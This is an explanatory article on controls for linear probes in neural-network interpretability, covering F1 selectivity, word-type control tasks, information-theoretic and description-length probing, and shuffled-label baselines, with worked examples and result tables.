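# F1 selectivity as a control for linear probes

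## What a linear probe's F1 score measures

F1 selectivity is a score for linear probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train on a neural network's internal states to test whether those states carry information about a concept. It is the probe's F1 score, which measures how well a classifier picks out the members of a class, minus the average F1 of a random guesser. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, used it to compare 17 encoders, networks that turn a picture or a word into a list of numbers, on 278 attributes of everyday objects, such as "is dangerous" or "lays eggs". The word "selectivity" comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who subtracted a probe's accuracy on randomly labelled data from its accuracy on the real task.

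### Training a probe

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, called the layer's representation of the input. The representation is frozen if researchers leave the trained network's weights unchanged and do all further training on stored copies of the vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, which take a reading at one spot and should not disturb what they measure. Their probes predicted the same classes that the network was learning to predict. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. They noted that one could also fit a probe to any other set of labels, and most probing since then has done so.

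In the work of Oneata and colleagues the items are 1,854 object concepts from THINGS, a collection of photographs sorted by object. For an image encoder they averaged the vectors of a concept's photographs. For Gemma and DeBERTa v3, two language models whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, they averaged over ten sentences containing the word. Older models such as GloVe store a fixed vector for each word, which they could look up directly. Either way, each concept ended up as one vector h. The labels came from GPT-4o, which judged every pairing of concept and attribute, more than 515,000 of them. It marked 299 concepts as dangerous and 83 as egg-laying. (On ten attributes that they checked, it recovered 94–100% of the positives that people had written down in an earlier dataset.)

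The probe for one attribute is then a logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in h, which together make up a vector w, and a constant b. From these it computes a score and squeezes the score into a probability:

s = w·h + b

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training means finding the w and b that make the correct labels as probable as possible. If y is 1 for a concept that has the attribute and 0 for one that lacks it, the quantity to minimise is the average, over the training concepts, of

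−[ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

The loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right. Training the probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which probes language models for signs of misconceptions, adds the sum of the squared weights divided by 2C, with C set to 1. Oneata and colleagues used no penalty. They trained a separate probe for each attribute, so every encoder has 278 probes.

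A linear probe is deliberately crude. It can only draw a flat boundary through the space of vectors, so if it separates the dangerous objects from the harmless ones, the encoder must already have placed the two groups on opposite sides of such a boundary, or nearly so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as testing whether a property is linearly accessible.

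### Testing on held-out items

A flat boundary restricts a classifier little when each vector contains more numbers than there are items. Greg Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained linear classifiers on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive in China, with 4,096 numbers per prompt. The classifiers sorted their training prompts perfectly, and from layer 3 onward they still did so after he shuffled the labels at random. Perfect training scores are not limited to tiny datasets of prompts. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. A perfect score on the training items is therefore close to worthless as evidence.

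The remedy is to score the probe on items it was not trained on. In Frank's experiment, the score with shuffled labels then dropped to about 50%, which is chance, while the score with true labels stayed between 73% and 100% across eight models. The simplest method is a single split. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses 1,600 sentences for fitting and 400 for testing. Oneata and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the concepts into five parts with about the same share of positives in each, then trained on four and tested on the fifth until each part had been the test set once. They repeated this with a new division and averaged the ten results.

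Each test set has about 370 concepts. About 60 are dangerous, but only 16 or 17 lay eggs, so finding one more or one fewer egg-layer changes the probe's recall by about six percentage points.

### From counts to F1

The probe outputs a probability, and the decision threshold sets how high that probability must be to count as a yes. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for scikit-learn, the Python library that Oneata and colleagues used, treats estimating the probability and making the decision as separate problems, like estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The default threshold is a probability of 0.5, or equivalently a score s of 0. Lowering it can only change negative predictions to positive ones.

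Comparing the probe's labels with the true ones gives four counts, which form the confusion matrix. True positives (TP) are items that have the attribute and that the probe labels positive. False positives (FP) lack the attribute, but the probe labels them positive. False negatives (FN) have the attribute, but the probe labels them negative. True negatives (TN) lack the attribute, and the probe labels them negative. Prevalence, p, is the share of the N items that have the attribute, (TP + FN)/N. The positive rate, q, is the share that the probe labels positive, (TP + FP)/N.

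Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give the standard definitions:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / N
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive labels that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of actual positives that the probe finds
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A probe with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

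The property "lays eggs" has 83 positives among 1,854 concepts, a prevalence of 4.5%. The first row below shows a classifier that labels every concept negative. The second shows a hypothetical probe that correctly labels 50 of the 83 positives but also labels 50 negatives as positive.

| Classifier | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels nothing positive | 0 | 0 | 83 | 1,771 | 95.5% | 0 |
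| Invented probe | 50 | 50 | 33 | 1,721 | 95.5% | 0.55 |

The two classifiers have the same accuracy, even though one of them found no egg-layers. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from true negatives, which are plentiful and easy to get. F1 has no term for true negatives, so the two classifiers get different F1 scores.

In *ChronoLens*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) probed language models on parliamentary speeches in five languages. Their probes for speech acts had accuracies of 0.95–0.97, but the most common class alone made up 0.84–0.96 of the held-out examples. The same probes with permuted labels scored only 0.05–0.21 lower.

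One solution is to balance the data. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) discards examples until positives and negatives are equal in number, so that favouring the majority class cannot inflate a probe's accuracy. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) keep the training data imbalanced and balance only the test set. They are concerned with monitoring AI systems for misbehaviour, where there may be thousands of innocent examples and only a handful of bad ones.

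Balancing the test set makes comparisons clean, but it hides how many of a probe's positive predictions would be false in the natural mix. The hypothetical probe above flags 60% of the egg-layers and just under 3% of the other concepts. Its precision would be about 0.96 on a balanced test set of 83 egg-layers and 83 other concepts, but it is 0.50 on the full list. Researchers who care about that difference keep the natural mix and report F1.

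Researchers need to report F1 for the positive class, though. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026), a dermatology paper, uses "weighted F1" because its classes are imbalanced. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each class, weighted by class size, so the majority class still has the most influence on the score. The classifier that never finds an egg-layer would have a weighted F1 of 0.93.

### What F1 gives away for free

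F1 can also be misleading, because a classifier can get a substantial score without using the representation, especially when positives are common. Suppose half the items have the attribute and a classifier labels every item positive. Its recall is 1, because it misses no positives, and its precision is 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Flipping a coin for each item would give an F1 of about 0.50.

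Lipton and colleagues proved that an uninformative classifier, one that assigns the same score to every item, maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive, whatever the prevalence. Positive labels assigned at random are correct at an average rate of p, the prevalence, however many there are, so adding more raises recall on average without lowering precision. The resulting F1 depends on how common the attribute is. Labelling every concept positive gives an F1 of 0.67 at a prevalence of one half, 0.28 for "is dangerous" and 0.09 for "lays eggs".

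Changing the threshold can raise a probe's F1 even when the encoder and the probe's weights stay the same. A probe for "is dangerous" that learned only the constant b, and used no information from the vectors, would give each concept a probability of about 0.16, the prevalence. At the default threshold of 0.5, it would label nothing positive and its F1 would be 0. At a threshold of 0.1, it would label everything positive and its F1 would be 0.28.

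Recall divided by precision equals q/p, so together they show how freely a probe gives out positive labels. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), logistic probes looked for two rare cell types, using class-balanced training so that mistakes on the rare class counted for more. The probes had high recall, low precision and F1 scores between 0.175 and 0.465, so they labelled far more cells positive than actually were. They had probably still found something real, because blind labelling reaches 0.175 only for a cell type that makes up nearly a tenth of the sample, and these types had three training examples each. Reaching that conclusion requires the calculation for blind labelling as well as the F1 score.

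### Three explanations for a good score

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. A probe could get such a score in at least three ways.

Researchers hope that a probe scores well because the representation encodes the concept. Even if it does, the network may never use that information, since a probe shows only that it is available in the vectors, as Barez and colleagues stress. The probe may instead be detecting a closely related concept. Everything that tastes good in the THINGS data is a food, so a probe for "tastes good" could score fairly well just by recognising food, as Oneata and colleagues acknowledge. *Where meaning lives* (2026) gives the same warning about probes for psychological properties of words.

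A high F1 score may also mean that the probe has memorised items. Hewitt and Liang ask: does the representation encode linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task?" Testing on held-out data catches the simplest form of memorisation, but a word can occur in both training and test sentences, and a probe that has memorised the word's usual label will then appear to have detected linguistic structure. Their control tasks give each word its own random label to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. The danger is smaller in the THINGS experiments because each concept is a single vector that appears in either the training set or the test set, but not both.

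Or the score owes something to how often the probe labels items positive, given how common the attribute is. F1 selectivity addresses this last possibility:

**F1 selectivity = raw F1 − expected F1 of a frequency-matched guesser ≈ raw F1 − p**

Raw F1 is the ordinary positive-class score. The frequency-matched guesser is a hypothetical classifier that ignores the vectors and labels items positive at random, with q equal to p, so its expected F1 is about p. Oneata and colleagues describe it as a probe that has learned only "a frequency bias". Subtracting this expected score lowers the invented egg probe's F1 only from 0.55 to 0.50, but it makes a large difference for common attributes.

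The encoders tested included a copy of the image encoder SigLIP with random, untrained weights. Its probes averaged a raw F1 of 26.8 out of 100 on the THINGS attributes and 59.8 on a second dataset, where each attribute was split at its median so that about half the concepts were positive. Judged by raw F1, the untrained network represents the second set of attributes more than twice as well as the first. After the subtraction, the average is higher on THINGS, at 15.4 compared with 9.3 on the second dataset.

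F1 selectivity corrects only for what a probe gains by labelling items positive at the attribute's own frequency. When half the items are positive, random guessing at that rate has an expected F1 of 0.50. A classifier that labels everything positive scores about 0.67, so its F1 selectivity is about 0.17, which is higher than the untrained SigLIP's on the median-split data.

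## Control tasks that a probe can solve by memorising words

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe could succeed by memorising words. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe receives the vector for one word in a sentence and has to name the word's grammatical category. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can recognise "dog" from its vector can get the answer right even if the vector holds nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word a random label, and a probe's accuracy at predicting these labels shows how well it can do by memorisation alone.

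### Building the control

The construction depends on the difference between word types and word tokens. A type is a distinct word and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types. For part-of-speech tagging, the control takes five steps:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one tag at random for each type, independently of the others. The tags come from the same set as the real ones (45 in the Penn Treebank, the annotated English corpus that Hewitt and Liang used), and each tag's chance of being drawn is its share of the real labels.
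3. Relabel every token with its type's tag, in the training and test sentences alike, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors with the new labels, and score it on the test sentences.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe with real labels. The difference is the selectivity.

Suppose the corpus is three short sentences, two for training and one for testing. Of the 11 tokens, five are nouns, three are verbs and three are determiners (all "the"). Each word type's control tag is therefore "noun" with probability 5/11, "verb" with probability 3/11 and "determiner" with probability 3/11. One possible draw tags "the" and "like" as verbs, "dogs" as a determiner, and "walk" and "tires" as nouns.

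| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the dogs walk | determiner, noun, verb | verb, determiner, noun |
| Training: the walk tires dogs | determiner, noun, verb, noun | verb, noun, noun, determiner |
| Test: dogs like the walk | noun, verb, determiner, noun | determiner, verb, verb, noun |

A probe that has memorised the control tags of the training words gets "dogs", "the" and "walk" right in the test sentence. The word "like" did not appear in the training data and its control tag was drawn at random, so the probe can do no better than predict "noun", which is right with probability 5/11. Averaged over possible draws, a probe's accuracy can therefore be at most 3/4 + 1/4 × 5/11, or about 86%.

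Hewitt and Liang state the general rule: the ceiling is the share of test tokens whose types occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on all the other tokens. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put it another way:

ceiling = 1 − (share of test tokens with unseen types) × (error rate of always guessing the commonest tag)

They point out that a plain lookup table reaches this ceiling without learning any parameters.

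In the real task, "walk" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the other two, so a lookup table would have two conflicting entries for it, and the correct one depends on the context. In the control task, every word type has exactly one tag, so context does not help predict it.

The probe's input, however, is a vector rather than the word itself, and in a model like ELMo the vector for "walk" changes from sentence to sentence. To do well on the control task, the probe therefore needs vectors from which it can identify the word, and enough capacity to store an arbitrary label for each of thousands of words.

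Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edge prediction. In the original task, the probe finds the word on which a given word grammatically depends. In "dogs like the walk", for example, "dogs" depends on "like". The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules with equal probability: its tokens always point to themselves, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. A fixed position would not work as a random label because some sentences would be too short to contain it, as a four-word sentence has no ninth word.

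### Results on ELMo

ELMo is a language model from 2018 that is long out of use, but the results on it are still a standard argument for linear probes. Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks that place one or two layers of nonlinear "hidden" units between the vector and the answer. By default each hidden layer had 1,000 units. The training set had almost 40,000 sentences. These are the accuracies for part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

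| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the linear probe and the network differ by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the control. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the network's advantage on real tags may come from its greater expressive power rather than from anything extra in ELMo. The linear probe can also memorise words, since it scored 71.2% on the control task, which has no grammar in it.

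Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the network's score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the control. Ten units can hold nearly all the information about parts of speech, but not a long table of arbitrary labels.

Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. It slightly raised control accuracy for the network with one hidden layer. Dropout is meant to stop a classifier from learning quirks of the training set that fail on the test set, but the control's word labels hold in both sets, so memorising them is not overfitting in the usual sense. Penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences did restrain the probe, though only within a narrow range of settings.

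The choice of probe is less clear for dependency edges. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7 for this default probe, but in the results table that figure belongs to the version with dropout.) The network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. This more powerful probe was 3.3 points better on the real task, which Hewitt and Liang took as a sign that a bilinear probe misses some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure. They accepted that a researcher might prefer the network in such a case, so they were not proposing to pick the most selective probe regardless of its accuracy.

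The control shows how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, not how much it gained by memorising on the real task, so the linear probe's 26.0 is also not the part of its 97.2 that comes from grammar. A lookup table of the real labels measures that gain more directly. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, using the vector of the last word before it. Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, and looking up which answer usually followed that last word was right 84.7% of the time. The probe reached about 93%, so only the last eight points or so need an explanation beyond the identity of one word.

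### Two layers that change places

Selectivity changed the ranking of ELMo's layers as well as the ranking of probes. Several earlier studies had found the first layer slightly better than the second for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
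|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Layer 2 has the best selectivity of the three, although its accuracy is hardly distinguishable from that of a network that has learned nothing about context. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word it has been given and use that as a clue. A probe on layer 2 has less access to this clue, so its 96.6% accuracy must come from something else.

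That is plausible, but the reversal comes entirely from the drop in control accuracy. Between layer 1 and layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy on real tags falls by 0.6 points, while its control accuracy falls by 6.0. A layer can gain selectivity because words are harder to identify from it, even if it represents grammar no better. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

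### Does the control measure the probe or the vectors?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that, by construction, only the probe can learn a control task. If that were strictly true, a probe's control accuracy would be about the same whatever vectors it was given. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this by running the same control on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy of GPT-2 with all its parameters reset to random values. Control accuracy was lower on the random copy, falling from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear probe and from 69.58% to 45.71% for a network with hidden layers.

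They had run into the problem while testing their own method. Instead of training a separate probe, they learned a string of artificial tokens that, when placed before a sentence, gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag. This method scored 74.48% on the control, which gave it a selectivity of 19.80, the lowest of the three, compared with 40.81 for the linear probe. Yet on the reset copy of GPT-2 it scored only 13.14% on the real tags, compared with 38.84% for the linear probe and 12.58% for always guessing the most common tag. Two standard checks on memorisation therefore gave opposite results, with the prompting method looking worst by selectivity and best by accuracy on the reset model.

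The objection is correct about the wording, and Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison depends on the same point. They explained the difference between layers 1 and 2 by how easily a probe can identify words from each, which makes sense only if control accuracy varies with the vectors. Their conclusion compares probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. Subtracting control accuracy therefore does not remove the probe's contribution and leave only the representation's. Selectivity is most reliable when the vectors stay the same and only the probe changes. If the encoder changes too, higher selectivity can come from better scores on the real task or worse scores on the control.

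An untrained network does not necessarily make words harder to identify. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, control accuracy was higher for the untrained network (75.7%) than for layer 1 of ELMo (71.2%), probably because they kept ELMo's trained word vectors beneath the untrained network, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything.

In some settings the issue hardly matters. Wang and colleagues probed saved copies of two Pythia language models from 19 points in their training. Control scores changed little from the first training step to the last, so for many concepts the selectivity curve was just the raw curve shifted by a constant.

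### Should a probe be bad at memorising?

Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole idea of holding a probe back. They start from information theory. Let T be the tag and R the vector. The information that the vector carries about the tag is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because that would require the true probabilities. A probe's average log loss on new data, written H_q(T | R), estimates it from above:

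H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + estimation error

The error measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. So H(T) − H_q(T | R) never overstates the information in the vector, and a better probe understates it by less. Researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the representation encodes structure or the probe has learned the task, because researchers find out what the representation contains by training a probe to learn the task well.

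They add two complaints about the control itself. First, real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but the control removes that ambiguity by giving each word one fixed label. Second, choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

The two groups also disagreed about one kind of error. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the network with a hidden layer often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural names. They suspected that it was combining two clues, "is a name" and "looks plural", into a distinction that ELMo itself did not make. Pimentel and colleagues answered that the network makes fewer errors overall, so it should mislead researchers less often. One type of error is not enough to resolve the disagreement.

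As Pimentel and colleagues themselves show, the information-theoretic argument also applies to useless encoders. They assume that BERT, a language model from Google, never gives two different words in context exactly the same vector. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same proof would hold for an untrained network that kept its inputs distinct, so the amount of information cannot distinguish a good encoder from a useless one.

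They can still differ in how easily a simple classifier extracts the information. Pimentel and colleagues concede that a linear probe's better score on one layer may show that the information there is more accessible, and they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" without offering one. The dispute is therefore smaller than the abstracts suggest. A researcher who wants to know whether the information is present at all should use the strongest probe available, though the answer is nearly always yes. Testing whether the encoder has arranged the information so that a simple classifier can use it requires a restricted probe.

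Ease of extraction affected the results of their own experiments too. They estimated how much information about parts of speech BERT adds to a baseline, fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8%. In Turkish it appeared to contain 4.2% less information than the baseline, which their theory rules out. They attributed this to the difficulty of training a good enough probe on limited data, even though they had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best.

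### Counting bits instead of correct answers

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a way to measure that ease. In its setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability P, sending that label takes −log₂ P bits. That is one bit when P is 0.5 and almost zero when P is 0.99.

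In the online code, the version that is easier to run, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels encoded as if all tags were equally likely, which takes about 5.5 bits per label with 45 tags. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next batch, which brings the total to 0.2%. They retrain and repeat at 0.4%, 0.8% and so on until Bob has all the labels. The description length is the total number of bits sent. If the labels have a simple relation to the vectors, the probe learns it early and most of the labels take few bits to send. Arbitrary word labels take many bits for much longer, because the probe has to be trained on each word before it can predict that word's label.

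Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Kilobits, real | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels take about 1.7 times as many bits to send. Another version of the method prunes unneeded units from the probe as it trains. At layer 0 it left 33 and 49 units in the hidden layers for the real labels, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Accuracy alone does not show that the random labels need more bits and a larger probe.

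The real tags take fewer bits to encode from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2. That agrees with the old ranking by accuracy and contradicts the ranking by selectivity, so layer 2's advantage does look like a product of the control. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing only the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 in accuracy (97.48 and 97.31 with one seed, 97.38 and 97.48 with another), but it never reversed their order in description length. Across ten probe sizes at layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control than on the real task eight times, but description length was greater for the control all ten times.

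### What a negative score means

A selectivity below zero means that a probe was better at reproducing random word labels than real ones. It does not mean that the probe did worse than chance on the real task, or that the representation lacks the concept. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, a network with one hidden layer found 92.5% of dependency edges from ELMo's first layer and still had a selectivity of −1.0. (For F1 selectivity, a negative score does mean that the probe did worse than random guessing at the attribute's prevalence.)

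The score is negative when the vectors make it easy to tell words apart and the real answer depends on more than the word. ELMo's layer 0 is a clear example because it has one vector per word, which is all the control requires, but that vector cannot show whether "walk" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

Wang and colleagues found the same thing in modern transformers with linear probes. Two of their twelve concepts were dependency length, the distance and direction from a word to the word it depends on, and dependency depth, the number of steps from a word to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. Both had negative selectivity at all 19 points in training, in both Pythia models. Wang and colleagues explain that a word's identity is easy to read from these models' vectors but does not determine its place in the tree. For example, "dogs" can be the subject of a short sentence or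 sit deep inside a subordinate clause. Selectivity for both concepts still rose steadily during training, which shows that the real probes were improving even while selectivity was negative. Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend caution in interpreting results for concepts whose selectivity is negative overall.

The same study contains the opposite distortion. For five concepts to do with word frequency, it used training and test data that shared none of the words or word sequences being scored, so memorising could not help the control probe. It scored these probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than guessing the average. The control's R² was always negative, so subtracting it raised selectivity above the probe's score on the real task, and for some concepts above 1.

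### Comparing languages

The ceiling rule matters most when the test data differ. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a word-type control for part-of-speech tagging in six African languages. They probed seven language models using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Selectivity at each model's best layer ranged from −0.82 to 43.13.

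Most of that range comes from differences between languages. All seven models score below 8 on Igbo and above 30 on isiXhosa. AfriBERTa's training data included Igbo but not isiXhosa, yet it has the lowest score of all on Igbo and scores 30.87 on isiXhosa. Aduah and Meyer attribute the Igbo results to the scarcity of related languages in the models' training data, and they note that earlier work also found lower tagging accuracy for Igbo.

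The control itself may cause part of the gap. IsiXhosa uses one long word where English uses several, so a test text is likely to contain many words that never occurred in training. These words lower the maximum possible score on the control, which raises selectivity even if the model represents no more grammar. Comparing models on the same language avoids this problem because the unseen words are the same for every model. On isiXhosa, a version of XLM-R-large with further training on isiXhosa and three related languages scores 43.13, compared with 38.15 for the original.

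A word-type control also needs words that recur. Aduah and Meyer could not see how to extend it to names that span several words, or to the topic of a whole news article, so they compared those probes with probes on untrained networks instead. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used randomly sampled labels as controls for five tasks about word meaning, and on all five, probes scored well below their real-task scores when given the random labels. In the THINGS data, concepts do not recur, so a probe that memorised a random label for "hammer" would never be given "hammer" again, and its control score would stay at chance.

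## Controls with shuffled labels

Like the THINGS experiments, many recent probing studies test their probes only on items that never occur in training, but researchers still train controls for them. They usually shuffle the labels across items, train a new probe of the same design and score it on held-out items. This control shows what the probe would score if its input contained no information about the answer. It does not measure memorisation, although it is often named after Hewitt and Liang.

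### Why the control falls to chance

Hewitt and Liang's ceiling for a word-type control is s + (1 − s) × c, where s is the share of test items that also occur in training and c is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If all four test words in the three-sentence example were new, s would be 0 and the ceiling would fall from 86% to 5/11, or 45%. A larger probe would not raise this ceiling, because the labels it memorised in training would not apply to the new words.

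Redrawing the label for every occurrence has the same effect, even when words recur. "Dog" might occur fifty times in the training sentences, sometimes labelled a noun and sometimes a verb, but none of those labels helps predict its label in a test sentence.

| | Test words also occur in training | Test words are all new |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per word | s + (1 − s) × c | c |
| New random label for each occurrence | c | c |

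The control can measure how much a probe memorises only in the top left cell, because only that cell allows memorisation. In every other cell the result is c, which depends on the labels and not on the probe.

Permuting the real labels gives nearly the same result as drawing new ones. With permutation, a label assigned to a training item is no longer available for a test item, which can push the control's accuracy slightly below chance in a small sample. Random variation has a larger effect. With 400 test items and two equally common labels, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so one shuffle gives a rough estimate of the baseline accuracy.

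### Finding the right floor

As a control in *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) shuffled the labels ten times, swapping whole sequences of labels between inputs. The paper is mainly about interventions. Jiang deletes the direction that a probe has found and shows that a new probe can still read the same information. The networks are small sequence models that track one of three things as they read: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (the parity task), the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects (the permutation task), or how many brackets are still open (the nesting task). In the nesting task, shuffling gave one string of brackets the depths belonging to another.

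| Task | Possible labels | 1 / number of labels | Computed baseline | Control probes | Real probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% | almost 100% |
| Permutations | 6 | 16.7% | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% | 93.8% or more |
| Nesting depth | 11 | 9.1% | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% | 100% |

The control scores stayed at the baseline and did not vary systematically between layers. Subtracting them therefore lowers every layer's score by the same amount and cannot change which layer scores highest.

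The baseline for nesting depth is much higher than 1/11 because depth depends on position. The first bracket must be an opening one, so the depth after it is always 1. The depth is odd after any odd number of brackets, and it must fall towards the end because every bracket has to be closed. These regularities remain when whole sequences are swapped. A probe that can decode position from the vector can predict the usual depth at that position, and will be right 24.2% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang takes 1/11 as the chance level for this task, so a probe that had learned only position would appear to be 15 points above chance.

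Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, also found a flat control. They studied networks that forecast quantities such as electricity use, and asked which component makes a property of the data linearly readable. The main candidates were attention, which moves information between positions, and the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. One of their models, PatchTST, cuts a series into segments of 16 time points and represents each as a vector. In the main tasks, the probe predicted which quartile a segment fell into on a property such as variance, so chance accuracy was 25%.

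The study's control gave every segment one of four labels at random. On PatchTST, control accuracy was between 25.30% and 25.33% at every layer. Selectivity subtracts control accuracy from the real probes' accuracy, which lowers scores by about 25 points but has little effect on the gain from one layer to the next. PatchTST's first layer raised accuracy by 26.71 points and selectivity by 26.70. Across four models, the gains in accuracy and selectivity differed by at most 0.05 points when averaged over eight datasets, and by up to 0.63 on a single dataset.

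A flat control can still be wrong for a task. Kim and Kim subtracted the same four-label control from all their classification tasks, including tasks with very uneven labels. In one of these, the probe had to name the strongest frequency band in a segment. One band was strongest so often that the probe on PatchTST's input vectors did no better than always naming that band. Kim and Kim call this task degenerate and leave it out of their main analysis, but its selectivity is still 68.3 points. Shuffling the task's own labels would have preserved their frequencies and given a selectivity of about zero. The paper's conclusions still hold because they rest on gains between layers, which don't change when the same control score is subtracted from every layer.

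Kim and Kim say that their control does not measure the probe's capacity. They also compared two probes for variance on PatchTST's input vectors, before any attention or feed-forward layer. On one dataset, a linear probe was right 38.9% of the time, while a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was right 99.0% of the time. The input vector is a linear transformation of the 16 values, so the larger probe could in effect recover them and compute the variance itself. This is a clear case of a probe learning the task, but a random-label control would miss it because the larger probe would also score 25% on random labels. Kim and Kim instead justify the linear probe on the grounds that PatchTST produces its forecast from these vectors with a linear layer, so the relevant test is whether a linear probe can read the information.

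### Leaving the control out

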